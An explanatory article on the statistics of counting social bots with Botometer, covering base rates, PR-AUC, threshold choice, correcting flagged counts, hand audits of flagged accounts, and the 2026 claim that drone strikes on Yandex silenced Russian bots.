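Botometer scores an account on its 200 most recent tweets, so the score can change as the account posts more. Someone who tweets 16 times a week replaces all 200 in about three months, but a protester who tweets 100 times a day replaces them in two days. If researchers score that protester a week after a march, the score may not reflect any of the tweets they collected during it. In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues recommend scoring accounts right after collecting the tweets.

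Daily changes in scores affect the total number of flagged accounts less than the list of names, because accounts that rise above the threshold may offset others that fall below it. But a researcher who scores accounts repeatedly and flags any that ever exceed the threshold will raise the false-positive rate. This method would flag at least 7.4% of the German politicians, compared with about 5.6% when Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used average scores.

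### Why ROC-AUC misses the problem

ROC-AUC depends only on recall, the share of bots that are flagged, and the false-positive rate, the share of humans that are flagged. Adding more humans of the same kind changes neither, so ROC-AUC stays the same however rare bots become. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and it falls as bots become rarer. The area under it, PR-AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector and roughly equal to the base rate for one that guesses at random.

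| Accounts compared | Bots in original data | ROC-AUC, original and at 15% | PR-AUC, original | PR-AUC at 15% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All accounts** | 40% | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| **US politicians and mostly English-language bots** | 65% | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| **German politicians and the same bots** | 64% | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| **German politicians and German-language bots** | 5% | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

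For the German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, ROC-AUC barely changed, while PR-AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.30, twice what random guessing would score. PR-AUC rose in the last row because bots were rarer in the original data than in the 15% mix.

ROC-AUC also gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all humans. The useful thresholds are crowded at the left edge of the ROC curve, where important differences are hard to see. At a recall of 20% and a base rate of 2%, lowering the false-positive rate from 2.5% to 0.5% would raise precision from 14% to 45% but move the point on the curve by only a fiftieth of the chart's width.

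A precision-recall curve depends on the assumed base rate of bots. If bots make up 2% of the accounts in a debate, a curve drawn for 15% will greatly overstate the detector's precision.

### Botometer's automation probability

Users kept reading Botometer's scores as probabilities, although its website explained that they were not. In 2018 the developers therefore added a number that does estimate the probability that an account is a bot, which they called the complete automation probability. Yang and colleagues described the method in 2019. It uses Bayes' rule, which for a bot score *S* gives:

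P(bot | *S*) = base rate × P(*S* | bot) / (base rate × P(*S* | bot) + (1 − base rate) × P(*S* | human))

This is the precision formula with an exact score in place of a flag. P(*S* | bot) is how common the score is among bots, and P(*S* | human) is how common it is among humans. The developers estimated both from labelled accounts and smoothed them into curves.

If a score is five times as common among bots as among humans, the chance that an account with that score is a bot depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots. The chance is 83% at a base rate of 50%, 47% at 15%, and 9% at 2%.

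The example also shows why 0.5 can be a poor threshold even for a calibrated score. Botometer's developers calibrated version 3 on data they describe as roughly half bots and half humans. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of calibration methods, gives a rule for adjusting the threshold when the mix changes. If the training data had one bot for every human but the debate has *r* bots for every human, an account is more likely than not to be a bot only when its calibrated score exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). This threshold is 0.85 at a base rate of 15% and 0.98 at 2%.

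The automation probability assumed a base rate of 15% for every account. The developers acknowledged that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher base rate and that, in general, users could supply their own. Users can adjust the probability by converting it to odds, dividing by the odds at 15% (0.176), and multiplying by the odds at the new base rate. A probability of 90% becomes 73% if 5% of the accounts are bots and 51% if 2% are.

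The 15% figure is itself based on a count of flagged accounts. It is the top of the 9–15% range in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, which scored about 14 million active accounts that tweeted in English. The study used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts and counted the accounts above it. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the figure came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody checked the flagged accounts by hand.

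On labelled accounts, the detector had a false-positive rate of 15% and a recall of 89%. At that false-positive rate, it would flag 15% of the accounts on a platform with no bots. The false-positive rate may have been different on Twitter as a whole, because the labelled accounts were not a random sample. Many came from a set with equal numbers of accounts at every level of bot score, which contained a much larger share of doubtful cases than Twitter does. Without error rates for the 14 million accounts, we can't tell how many of the 15% flagged as bots were human.

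The developers have also described the automation probability in two ways. In 2019 it was the probability that an account with a particular score is automated. In *Botometer 101* it is the probability that an account with "a given score or greater" is automated, which is the precision of a threshold set at that score. The second number is usually higher, because it includes accounts that look even more like bots. For example, if 40 of 100 accounts scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 are bots, and 80 of 100 scoring above 0.95 are, precision at a threshold of 0.90 is 60%. But an account that scores 0.92 has only a 40% chance of being a bot.

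### Is counting flagged accounts circular?

Besides auditing individual accounts, Gallwitz and Kreil make a theoretical objection to the usual way of measuring bot activity. Researchers can choose a threshold that finds as many or as few bots as they expect. Among the German parties' followers that Gallwitz and Kreil scored in 2019, 51.8% were above 0.76 and 67% were above 0.5. They argue that keeping a standard threshold doesn't help, because researchers who do so assume that bots are as common in the debate as in the data used to build the detector.

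They also put the argument formally. To make as few mistakes as possible, a detector should classify an account with features *x* as a bot only if

*p* × P(*x* | bot) > (1 − *p*) × P(*x* | human)

where *p* is the share of bots. But *p* is what the study is trying to measure, so Gallwitz and Kreil call the method "a textbook example of circular reasoning". They allow an exception for cases where the features of bots and humans hardly overlap, and point out that Botometer's scores overlap a great deal.

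They are right that raw counts are unreliable. With the error rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full collection, Botometer would flag 5.1% of accounts as bots when the true share is 15%, because the bots it misses far outnumber the humans it wrongly flags. If only 2% of accounts were bots, it would flag 2.8%, because false positives would outnumber missed bots. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) proves that for any fixed pair of error rates, a raw count is correct on average at only one true share, which is false-positive rate / (1 − recall + false-positive rate). With the error rates used here, that share is 3%.

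The count is biased but not purely circular, because once the researcher fixes the threshold, the count still rises with the true share of bots. The formal argument is about how best to classify each account. A researcher who wants only the overall share can use any threshold, even a badly chosen one, if she knows how often it mislabels humans as bots and bots as humans.

### Correcting the count

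The flagged share is base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate. Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, though *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) traces its use back to at least the 1960s. The correction is also standard in machine learning, and *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) states it in the form above.

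In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's resampled collection, Botometer flagged 5.085% of the accounts, with a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 2.453%. The corrected estimate of the share of bots is (5.085 − 2.453)/(20 − 2.453), or 15%. They also tried a threshold of 0.25 on the automation probability, which gave a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.29. At that threshold, Botometer flagged 7.9% of the accounts, with a false-positive rate of about 4.2%, and the corrected estimate is again 15%. A researcher therefore can't get a preferred answer by moving the threshold, because the correction accounts for the change in the raw count. The match is exact only because the error rates came from the same accounts as the counts.

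The correction can fail badly if the error rates are wrong. If a researcher used the German false-positive rate of 5.6% and recall of 10% for the same 5.1% of flagged accounts, the estimated share of bots would be about −11%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an impossible result means that no true share could have produced the observed count with those error rates. Such a result is at least a clear warning, whereas smaller mistakes in the rates give believable estimates. With a recall of 20%, an assumed false-positive rate of 1% gives an estimate of 21.5%, while 4% gives 6.8%.

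Edwards and colleagues suspect that the biggest barrier to using the correction is a lack of good information about error rates. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from an earlier study in which one of only 32 uninfected people had tested positive.

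Bot researchers face the same difficulty. Suppose someone uses Botometer to score 100,000 accounts, and its error rates are the same as in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full collection but have been estimated from 200 labelled bots and 500 labelled humans. By Edwards and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the estimated bot share is about 4 percentage points, so if the estimate is 15%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%. Scoring a million accounts would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating the error rates on so few labelled accounts.

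Without using any detector, labelling 700 randomly chosen accounts from the debate and counting the bots would estimate the share of bots with a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. With a detector this weak, the correction is therefore useful mainly when someone has already measured the error rates on similar accounts.

A detector can still make hand labelling more efficient. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, suggest using its scores to choose accounts to label, for example by oversampling rare scores. The researcher then weights each group by its share of the collection. In the collection with 15% bots, 59% of the flagged accounts and 12.6% of the unflagged ones are bots, so the estimate is 0.051 × 59% + 0.949 × 12.6%, or 15%. The unflagged accounts contribute 12 of those 15 percentage points. A researcher who checked only the flagged accounts would learn the detector's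 precision but not how many bots it missed.

### When an event changes how people behave

Error rates measured in a quiet month may not hold during a protest. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the correction works if the proportions of bots and humans change but each group still looks as it did before. But people's habits change during a protest, which can raise the false-positive rate.

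Wu and Resnick, who mention Botometer as a typical detector for such work, compare this assumption with the assumption that accounts with a given score are as likely to be bots as before. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose 15% of accounts are bots in a quiet month and Botometer flags 5.1% of accounts that month, then flags 8% during a protest.

| What stays the same | Estimated share of bots during the protest |
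|---|---|
| **Recall and false-positive rate** | 32% |
| **Share of bots among flagged accounts and among unflagged ones** | 16% |
| **Recall and the number of bots, while humans become more bot-like** | 15% |

The first assumption exaggerates a change in the flagged share, and the second shrinks it. The first seems more natural for bots, since software causes an account's behaviour, but it fails if the protest changes how people behave. In the third case, the false-positive rate would have to rise from 2.5% to 5.9%, which is close to the rate for the German politicians. The detector's output is identical in all three cases, so only labelling accounts from the protest itself can distinguish them.

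A better detector makes the estimate less sensitive to these assumptions. *BotPercent* calibrated several detectors and then combined their scores. In tests on Twitter communities where the share of bots was set at levels from 10% to 90%, its estimates stayed close to the truth, while other detectors badly overestimated or underestimated the share. This is good evidence that a detector need not simply return the share of bots in its training data. But the communities came from TwiBot-22, one of the datasets used to train BotPercent, and the tests did not cover shares below 10%, where false positives matter most.

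### Choosing a threshold by cost

Estimating a share and acting against an account call for different thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that an account is a bot. Acting against it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper only when

*p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

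If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, an account should be labelled a bot only when the probability that it is one is at least 50%. If a false positive is four times as bad, the minimum is 80%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Charles Elkan, who set it out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

The following costs are invented. The last two columns show how many times more likely a detector must be to flag a bot than to flag a human for the accounts it flags to reach, on average, the minimum probability of being bots.

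| Action | Cost of a false positive, if a miss costs 1 | Minimum probability | Ratio needed at 15% bots | Ratio needed at 2% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask the owner to pass a quick human check** | 0.25 | 20% | 1.4 | 12 |
| **Exclude the account from a dataset** | 1 | 50% | 5.7 | 49 |
| **Label the account publicly as a bot** | 4 | 80% | 23 | 196 |
| **Remove the account** | 19 | 95% | 108 | 931 |

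Botometer's ratio in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full collection was about 8. At a 15% base rate, that would justify the human check and the exclusion, but at 2% it would justify none of the four actions. Katyal's detector, with a ratio of 42, would justify a public label but not removal at 15%, and would fall just short of justifying exclusion at 2%. A platform that wants to remove accounts should use a higher threshold or look for further evidence, such as login records.

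Wrongly removing an account silences a person, perhaps for the rest of a campaign, though an appeal can reduce the harm. Excluding an account from a dataset doesn't affect its owner directly, so a researcher can accept more false positives than a platform. But the owner will never know to complain, and the errors may not be random. If a detector tends to flag tireless activists, excluding them removes the most committed side of a debate from the results.

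Removing flagged accounts may also do little to reduce the share of bots. In the collection with 15% bots, removing the accounts flagged at a threshold of 0.76 would lower that share only to 12.6%. With the German error rates, a researcher would remove three people for every bot, and 14.4% of the remaining accounts would still be bots. It makes sense to run the analysis both with and without the flagged accounts, but if most of the bots are in both versions, similar results are only weak evidence that bots didn't affect the findings.

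The costs also vary from account to account. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can have its own threshold. A missed bot with 500 posts distorts a dataset more than one with five, but wrongly excluding a person with 500 posts also removes more genuine opinion. If both costs grow in proportion to the number of posts, the threshold stays the same. A platform should set a higher threshold for removing an account that thousands of people rely on for news of a protest than for removing a dormant one, because wrongly removing the first is much worse.

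A single default threshold can't suit all Botometer users, because they disagree about which error is worse. Yang and colleagues surveyed visitors to the Botometer website in 2018 and received 731 usable responses. Overall, respondents were about equally concerned about false positives and missed bots, but occasional users worried more about false positives and frequent users more about missed bots. Yang and colleagues suggest that an occasional user may be checking whether their own account looks like a bot, while a frequent user might be an advertiser counting a celebrity's fake followers.

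## Checking the verdicts against the real event

To correct a bot count, researchers need to know the detector's error rates for the debate they are studying. External validation measures these rates using evidence that was not used to build the detector. Researchers can run the detector on accounts known to belong to real people, inspect the accounts it flagged, or compare its results with other detectors, platform records, leaked documents and sudden changes in activity.

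### Accounts whose owners are known

In April 2018 Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on every member of the US Congress who was on Twitter. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it flagged 47% of them as bots. When they repeated the test in May 2019, it flagged 0.4%.

Botometer seemed to have become far better at recognising humans. But that same month it still flagged many people in other groups.

| People tested in May 2019 | Share flagged as bots |
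|---|---|
| **Members of the US Congress** | 0.4% |
| **NASA-related accounts** | 10.5% |
| **Nobel laureates** | 12% |
| **Female directors** | 14% |
| **Reuters journalists** | 17.7% |
| **UN Women staff** | 21.9% |
| **Staff of the German news agency dpa** | 35.9% |

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added the members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. They have no proof, but it would explain why Botometer classified members of Congress so much more accurately than everyone else. If they are right, the second test measured only how well Botometer classified accounts from its own training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the tool on the accounts of people who became public figures after the developers collected that data, such as newly elected politicians.

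Public figures also differ from the voters and protesters in a typical study. Cresci and colleagues object that media teams usually run public figures' accounts, so the results may overstate or understate a detector's accuracy on ordinary users. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose politicians because they expected verified badges and public profiles to make them easy cases. These arguments conflict, but both are reasonable. The table is good evidence that Botometer flagged many real people, but the 35.9% for dpa's staff can't be applied to people posting about an election. Gallwitz and Kreil also give no group sizes, so it is unclear how precise the percentages are.

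Researchers can likewise use known bots to test recall. Botometer missed 36% of a set of bots from New Scientist and 60.7% of those listed by Botwiki, although Botwiki's bots are openly automated. Researchers can also build their own bots, so that they know the labels are correct. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, an earlier study by Grimme and colleagues did this with partly and fully automated accounts, and Botometer could not classify them precisely. But these bots may behave quite differently from those a political operator designs.

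### Inspecting the flagged accounts

The most direct way to measure a detector's precision in a real debate is to examine the accounts it flagged there. Gallwitz and Kreil asked the researchers behind several Botometer studies for their lists of flagged accounts, but found the researchers extremely reluctant to share them. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore replicated one study and obtained the list from another.

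Gallwitz and Kreil replicated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had examined the Twitter followers of seven German parties around the 2017 federal election. Keller and Klinger reported that the share of bots rose during the campaign from 7.1% to 9.9%, or about 83,000 accounts. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored the parties' followers again in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 accounts, or 51.8%. They knew of no reason for the followers to have changed so much in 20 months, and a change in Botometer's scoring seems a more likely explanation than a fivefold increase in the share of bots.

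Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109. They read the tweets and conversations, looked for unusual timing and checked which apps had sent the tweets. They concluded that none of the 109 was a bot. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. When the researchers created new accounts and posted a single tweet, Botometer gave those accounts nearly the maximum score too. Many others had been inactive for months or years. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

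A list of followers contains many such quiet accounts, so it is an especially hard test for Botometer. The second study avoided most of them because it used accounts that had tweeted. Dunn and colleagues had collected about five million accounts that tweeted about vaccines between 2017 and 2019, and Botometer flagged 197,971 of them (3.8%) at a threshold of 0.5. They gave the flagged accounts to Gallwitz and Kreil, who took every 1,500th one, for a sample of 132. Of these, 11 no longer existed.

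Of the remaining 121 accounts, 116 showed no sign of automation. They included a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization, all using their real names. At least two accounts were in the study only because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations and sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The other five were automated but harmless, and none was spreading criticism of vaccines. One was a Dutch feed of research jobs, and another retweeted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy.

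If those 121 accounts are typical, about 190,000 of the accounts that Dunn and colleagues counted as bots belonged to people or ordinary organisations. Their main conclusion still holds, since they had found that bots played only a limited role in spreading criticism of vaccines.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two checks by other teams during the Covid-19 pandemic. In a study of the debate about masks, He and colleagues labelled 500 randomly chosen accounts by hand. Poddar and colleagues, who studied opinions about vaccines, inspected all 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675.

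| Debate | Flagged accounts inspected | Automated accounts among them |
|---|---|---|
| **German party followers** | 109 | 0 |
| **Vaccines, 2017–2019** | 121 | 5 |
| **Masks** | 29 | 0 |
| **Vaccines during the pandemic** | 68 | 1 |

Together, the four audits found six automated accounts among 327 flagged ones, a precision of about 2%. The exact figure means little because the studies used different thresholds and kinds of sample. But three separate teams found the same problem, so it is hard to attribute to one team's bias.

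### What finding no bots can prove

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of malicious social bots following the German parties is zero, but their sample can't rule out a few thousand. If a share *p* of the flagged accounts are bots, the probability that a random sample of 109 contains none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁹. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 2.7%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, bots could make up as much as 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,300. When no bots are found among *n* inspected accounts, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

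The formula assumes random sampling, but Gallwitz and Kreil took accounts at fixed intervals. This probably makes little difference, because bots are unlikely to occur at every 2,500th place in the list, and fixed intervals allow others to repeat the selection. A more serious assumption is that the auditors recognise every bot. In the experiment with the Rome election bots and other social spambots, paid annotators recognised only 24%. If the auditors were no better, finding no bots among 109 accounts would be compatible with a bot share of up to 11%. Gallwitz and Kreil looked much more carefully than paid annotators usually do, and in the vaccine audit they often established who owned the account, which makes this error unlikely.

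Inspecting flagged accounts also doesn't show how many bots the detector missed. Gallwitz and Kreil did not inspect the 251,419 party followers below the threshold. They assume that Botometer does no worse than chance, in which case bots can't be more common among unflagged accounts than among flagged ones. Their figures cast some doubt on this assumption. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the party followers but only about 39% of the Botwiki bots. If the bots following the parties resembled Botwiki's, they would have been more common among the unflagged accounts. But purchased followers that hardly ever tweet would probably have scored much higher than Botwiki's bots. Only an inspection of unflagged accounts could show whether the assumption holds.

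The mask study was better designed in this respect, because the researchers drew their 500 accounts without regard to the Botometer score. They found no bots, which suggests that bots made up at most about 0.6% of the accounts in the debate. Botometer flagged 29 of the 500, a false-positive rate of 5.8%. He and colleagues disregarded its verdicts, since many of the users were people who tweeted a lot.

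Even this design can't measure recall if there are no bots in the sample. If 2% of accounts were bots, 500 accounts would contain about ten of them. If the detector flagged five of those, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### The reply to Gallwitz and Kreil

In the most detailed reply, Cresci and colleagues argue that it is unfair to judge a detector by a narrower definition of a bot than the one it was built to apply. Two of those colleagues, Yang and Menczer, helped develop Botometer.

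The principle is right, but it makes little difference to these results. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts in the party audit that had posted through other apps, two from Facebook or Instagram and six from games. Counting all eight as bots would raise the precision from zero to about 7%. In the vaccine audit, the five harmless bots already give a precision of 4%. If all 11 missing accounts were also bots, it would be 12%. Gallwitz and Kreil may not have mentioned every partly automated account, but they would have to have left out many more to justify Botometer's counts.

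Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling criteria within the same paper and never published a rubric. They have a point, because Gallwitz and Kreil count the Dutch job feed as a bot but treat the main Reuters account as a human wrongly flagged, even though news agencies' accounts often post headlines automatically. Gallwitz and Kreil were also hardly neutral, having published an article called "The Social Bot Fairy Tale" in 2019. But they released the full list of accounts they inspected, with a score and a comment for each, so anyone who disagrees can relabel the accounts, which few of the studies they criticise allow.

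The objection to their broadest conclusion is stronger, because Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing a single detector. Their audits did not cover methods that compare accounts with one another, which is how researchers found the Rome election bots. Those accounts also seem to be credible examples of malicious social bots, which Gallwitz and Kreil say they have yet to see. But Botometer's errors affect a large part of the literature, since a Google Scholar search in May 2022 returned 1,720 results for the tool and its earlier name.

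Cresci and colleagues respond to the claim that bot research is useless by citing its successes. Platforms have used academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, and have removed other accounts after a study named them. In at least two further cases, platforms independently removed accounts that matched a study's findings. Those two studies were about the manipulation of cryptocurrencies and stock trading. They show that researchers can find real bots, but they don't show that any published bot percentage for an election was accurate.

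Gallwitz and Kreil have shown that nearly all the accounts Botometer flagged were people in the debates that anyone has checked, though this doesn't rule out malicious bots in politics. Cresci and colleagues have shown that some detection methods find real campaigns, but they haven't produced an audit that confirmed a Botometer count from an election or protest. Until someone does, such counts deserve little trust.

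### Agreement between detectors

Researchers who don't have time for an audit can run a second detector and see whether it agrees. Cresci and colleagues recommend this as one way to confirm a verdict, but they also cite *Bot, or not?* (Martini, Samula and colleagues, 2021) as a warning that detectors often disagree. *Bot, or not?* compared three detection methods in five political debates. Keller and Klinger, who produced the 9.9% estimate for the German parties, co-wrote it.

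Two detectors can disagree even when each is right about the accounts it was designed to find. One may look for accounts that retweet in unison, for example, and the other for purchased followers. A researcher who uses only one will therefore report a number that depends on which one they chose.

Agreement between detectors is more reassuring when they make different mistakes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and each of two detectors has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Each detector alone flags 160 bots and 490 people, a precision of about 25%.

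| Overlap between the detectors' false positives | Bots flagged by both | People flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only what chance would produce** | 128 | about 25 | 84% |
| **Half of them** | 128 | 245 | 34% |
| **All of them** | 128 | 490 | 21% |

In the last row, requiring agreement misses some of the bots without removing any false positives. Real detectors often make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on the same public collections. If two detectors have learned that nearly silent accounts are bots, both will flag the woman who wrote to Microsoft.

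### Suspensions and takedown lists

A platform can see login records and registration details that outsiders can't, so its decision to suspend an account is useful evidence. In August 2026 Elmas looked up the status of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked with Botometer on a single day. The platform had suspended 22.3% of them, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. After adjusting for bot scores, followers, number of tweets, political profiles and the date of the check, the odds of suspension were still 2.28 times as high for these 801 accounts.

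Suspensions also became more common as bot scores rose, from 6.5% of accounts in the lowest-scoring group to 23.3% in the highest. Both the crowd's suspicion and Botometer's score were therefore somewhat informative. But the platform had suspended fewer than a quarter of the accounts in either the most suspected group or the highest-scoring one.

Platforms suspend people as well as bots, for abuse and other offences, so a suspension rate can't be converted into a share of bots without knowing how often the platform suspends each. If it suspends 40% of bots and 10% of people, a rate of 22.3% implies that 41% of the accounts were bots. If it suspends 80% of bots and still 10% of people, the same rate implies about 18%. Elmas does not claim that suspicion caused the suspensions, although people who check an account may also report it.

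An account can disappear from a sample of tweets without being suspended. Elmas examined 2,500 accounts that had vanished from a 1% sample of tweets after someone checked them, and 2,500 that had not. Suspension was slightly less common among the vanished accounts (11.0% against 13.3%). Many of the other vanished accounts had stopped tweeting, so a researcher who treated every vanished account as a confirmed bot would mostly be counting inactive users.

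Lists of accounts that a platform has removed for running an influence operation are stronger evidence, because the platform has tied the accounts to a particular operator. A researcher can run a detector on the list and count how many accounts it flags. This doesn't measure false positives, since the list contains no ordinary users. It also gives a misleading recall if some of the accounts belonged to paid trolls, which a bot detector isn't designed to flag. The list covers only the operations that the platform found.

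If a platform removes accounts for its own reasons after researchers have published verdicts on them, the two have reached the same conclusion separately. If the platform acts because of the study, its removals add little evidence unless it first checked its own records. Either way, the removal rate among flagged accounts should be compared with the rate among similar unflagged accounts. A 20% rate among flagged accounts supports the verdicts if the platform removed 1% of the unflagged ones, but offers little support if it removed 19%.

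### Leaks and admissions

Internal documents or a statement from an operator can reveal who ran an account, how much of the work software did and who paid for it, which the account's behaviour seldom shows. A leaked list of account names would be an excellent test of recall for that one operation. It would be little help in judging recall for other operations, because careless or unlucky operators may work differently from those who never get caught. Sellers of fake accounts also have a reason to exaggerate the size of their networks.

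Many disclosures are too general to confirm any verdict. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, became a whistleblower in 2022, and according to Cresci and colleagues, his disclosures supported Elon Musk's complaints about bots. But testimony that a company handles bots badly doesn't show which accounts are bots. Investigations can also uncover deceptive accounts that may not be automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mention that German journalists discovered a network of sockpuppets, accounts under false identities, that inflated the engagement of politicians from the far-right AfD. People can run sockpuppets by hand, so this discovery doesn't establish that the accounts were bots.

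### Sudden silences

If bots depend on a particular computer network, they should stop posting when it fails. In October 2026, some people used this reasoning to claim that Ukrainian drone strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russia's bots. The strikes hit Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and the Vladimir region on 11 October, and supporters of the claim soon cited two charts as evidence.

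The first was Cloudflare's chart of traffic from Yandex's web crawlers, which really had fallen almost to zero. Cloudflare is a company that helps websites recognise and block automated visitors. Reuter (2026), in *Aus brennenden Rechenzentren in Russland wird kein Bot-Ausfall bei der AfD*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, found that Cloudflare's figures for Russia as a whole showed no clear drop in bot traffic. Those figures would probably miss many malicious social bots anyway, since these pose as people. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, adds that the line on the chart covered only "verified" bots, whose operators are known to Cloudflare, so it was unlikely to include a covert propaganda network.

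The second chart appeared to show activity around the AfD falling by 56%. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared it with the words "If confirmed", and his post received about four million views. Faktenfackel's *Yandex-Angriffe und AfD-Bots*, a German fact-check, points out that the chart gave no platform or source and did not define "activity". Its time axis ran to 15 October, four days after the Czech politician posted it. A Green councillor who had also shared the chart admitted later that he or she had copied it from another post without checking.

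Better data gave little support to the claim about the AfD. Faktenfackel quotes figures from X's chatbot, Grok, comparing German-language posts that mentioned four parties on Saturday 10 October and Sunday 11 October.

| Party mentioned | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| **AfD** | −19.3% |
| **CDU** | −17.8% |
| **SPD** | −36.8% |
| **Greens** | −28.6% |

Posts about the AfD fell by less than the average for the other three parties, which was about 28%. These figures are weak evidence, because another fact-checker could not reproduce them and they include posts by critics of each party. But they show why a comparison group is necessary. Someone who saw only the first row might have attributed to the drones a drop that was probably normal for a Sunday. Holnburger told netzpolitik.org that Russian disinformation usually declines at weekends, and that his organisation, the German research centre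 CeMAS, had so far seen no drop in artificial likes and retweets. He cautioned that it was too early to be sure.

*Gekaufte Mehrheit* (Deilmann, 2026) mentions a data expert who noticed accounts that were "suddenly terribly quiet". Some accounts of every political persuasion go quiet on any given weekend, so anyone who picks accounts afterwards because they have gone quiet is bound to find a silence. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a better test. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, was already following the Russia-linked networks before the strikes, and it found that they kept their usual weekly rhythm.

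Some evidence points the other way. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation reported a sharp fall in the activity of suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram after the strikes, according to a later Texty.org.ua article. The centre is a government body in a country at war with Russia, which gives it an interest in the result but doesn't make its data wrong. The partial dip in pro-Kremlin messaging that Vivdych reported, on three of five topics on 8 and 11 October, is weaker evidence. 11 October was a Sunday, when people may post less anyway. And if each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on each day, independently of the others, at least three would fall on both days about 10% of the time.

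Even if the accounts did go silent, that would not prove they were bots. Reuter notes that the strikes also disrupted payment apps, maps and websites in Russia, and people there who lost their connection would have stopped posting too. Silence may therefore indicate where an account's operators are, or which services they depend on, but not whether they use software to post.

A convincing test would start from a list of accounts drawn up before the failure. It would compare their activity with their own activity on the same weekdays in earlier weeks, and with that of similar accounts that did not depend on the damaged network. If the listed accounts stopped when the network failed and resumed when it recovered, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a newsletter's running check of the claim, set a good example by stating what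 would change its assessment. On 12 October it rated the claim's credibility "low". It said it would raise the rating to "mixed" if independent data showed a drop in posting, to "credible" if researchers tied the drop to the strikes, and to "confirmed" if platforms linked named operations to Yandex.

Outsiders can rarely get such data in time, because applications under the European access rules are slow and often fail, as Holnburger points out.

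### How to audit a detector's verdicts

A hand audit of accounts from the debate itself remains the best check available to outsiders. Researchers should save each account's profile and recent posts when they collect the data, so that coders can still judge accounts that later disappear. Gallwitz and Kreil had to drop 11 of their 132 vaccine accounts because only their account numbers remained.

The audit should cover both flagged and unflagged accounts. As in Wu and Resnick's method, researchers can divide the scores into ranges, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. Borderline accounts should have their own stratum, because a small shift in the threshold would change their classification.

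Cresci and colleagues recommend that several people label the accounts independently, using a published rubric that fits the detector's definition of a bot. The rubric should specify whether scheduled and cross-posted messages count as automation, what evidence is sufficient, and when to answer "can't tell". It helps to ask separately whether software posts from the account, whether the account misrepresents who runs it, and whether it is trying to manipulate opinion. Researchers with different definitions of a bot can then calculate precision from the same labels. For the vaccine audit, precision would be 4% if any automated account counts as a bot and zero if only manipulative accounts do.

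The coders should not know an account's score or which stratum it came from. Someone who knows that a detector has flagged every account on the list may look harder for signs of automation, and someone who expects the detector to be wrong may dismiss those signs. Researchers can also test the coders by hiding some known bots and known people among the accounts. If the coders recognise only 12 of 50 hidden bots, their failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

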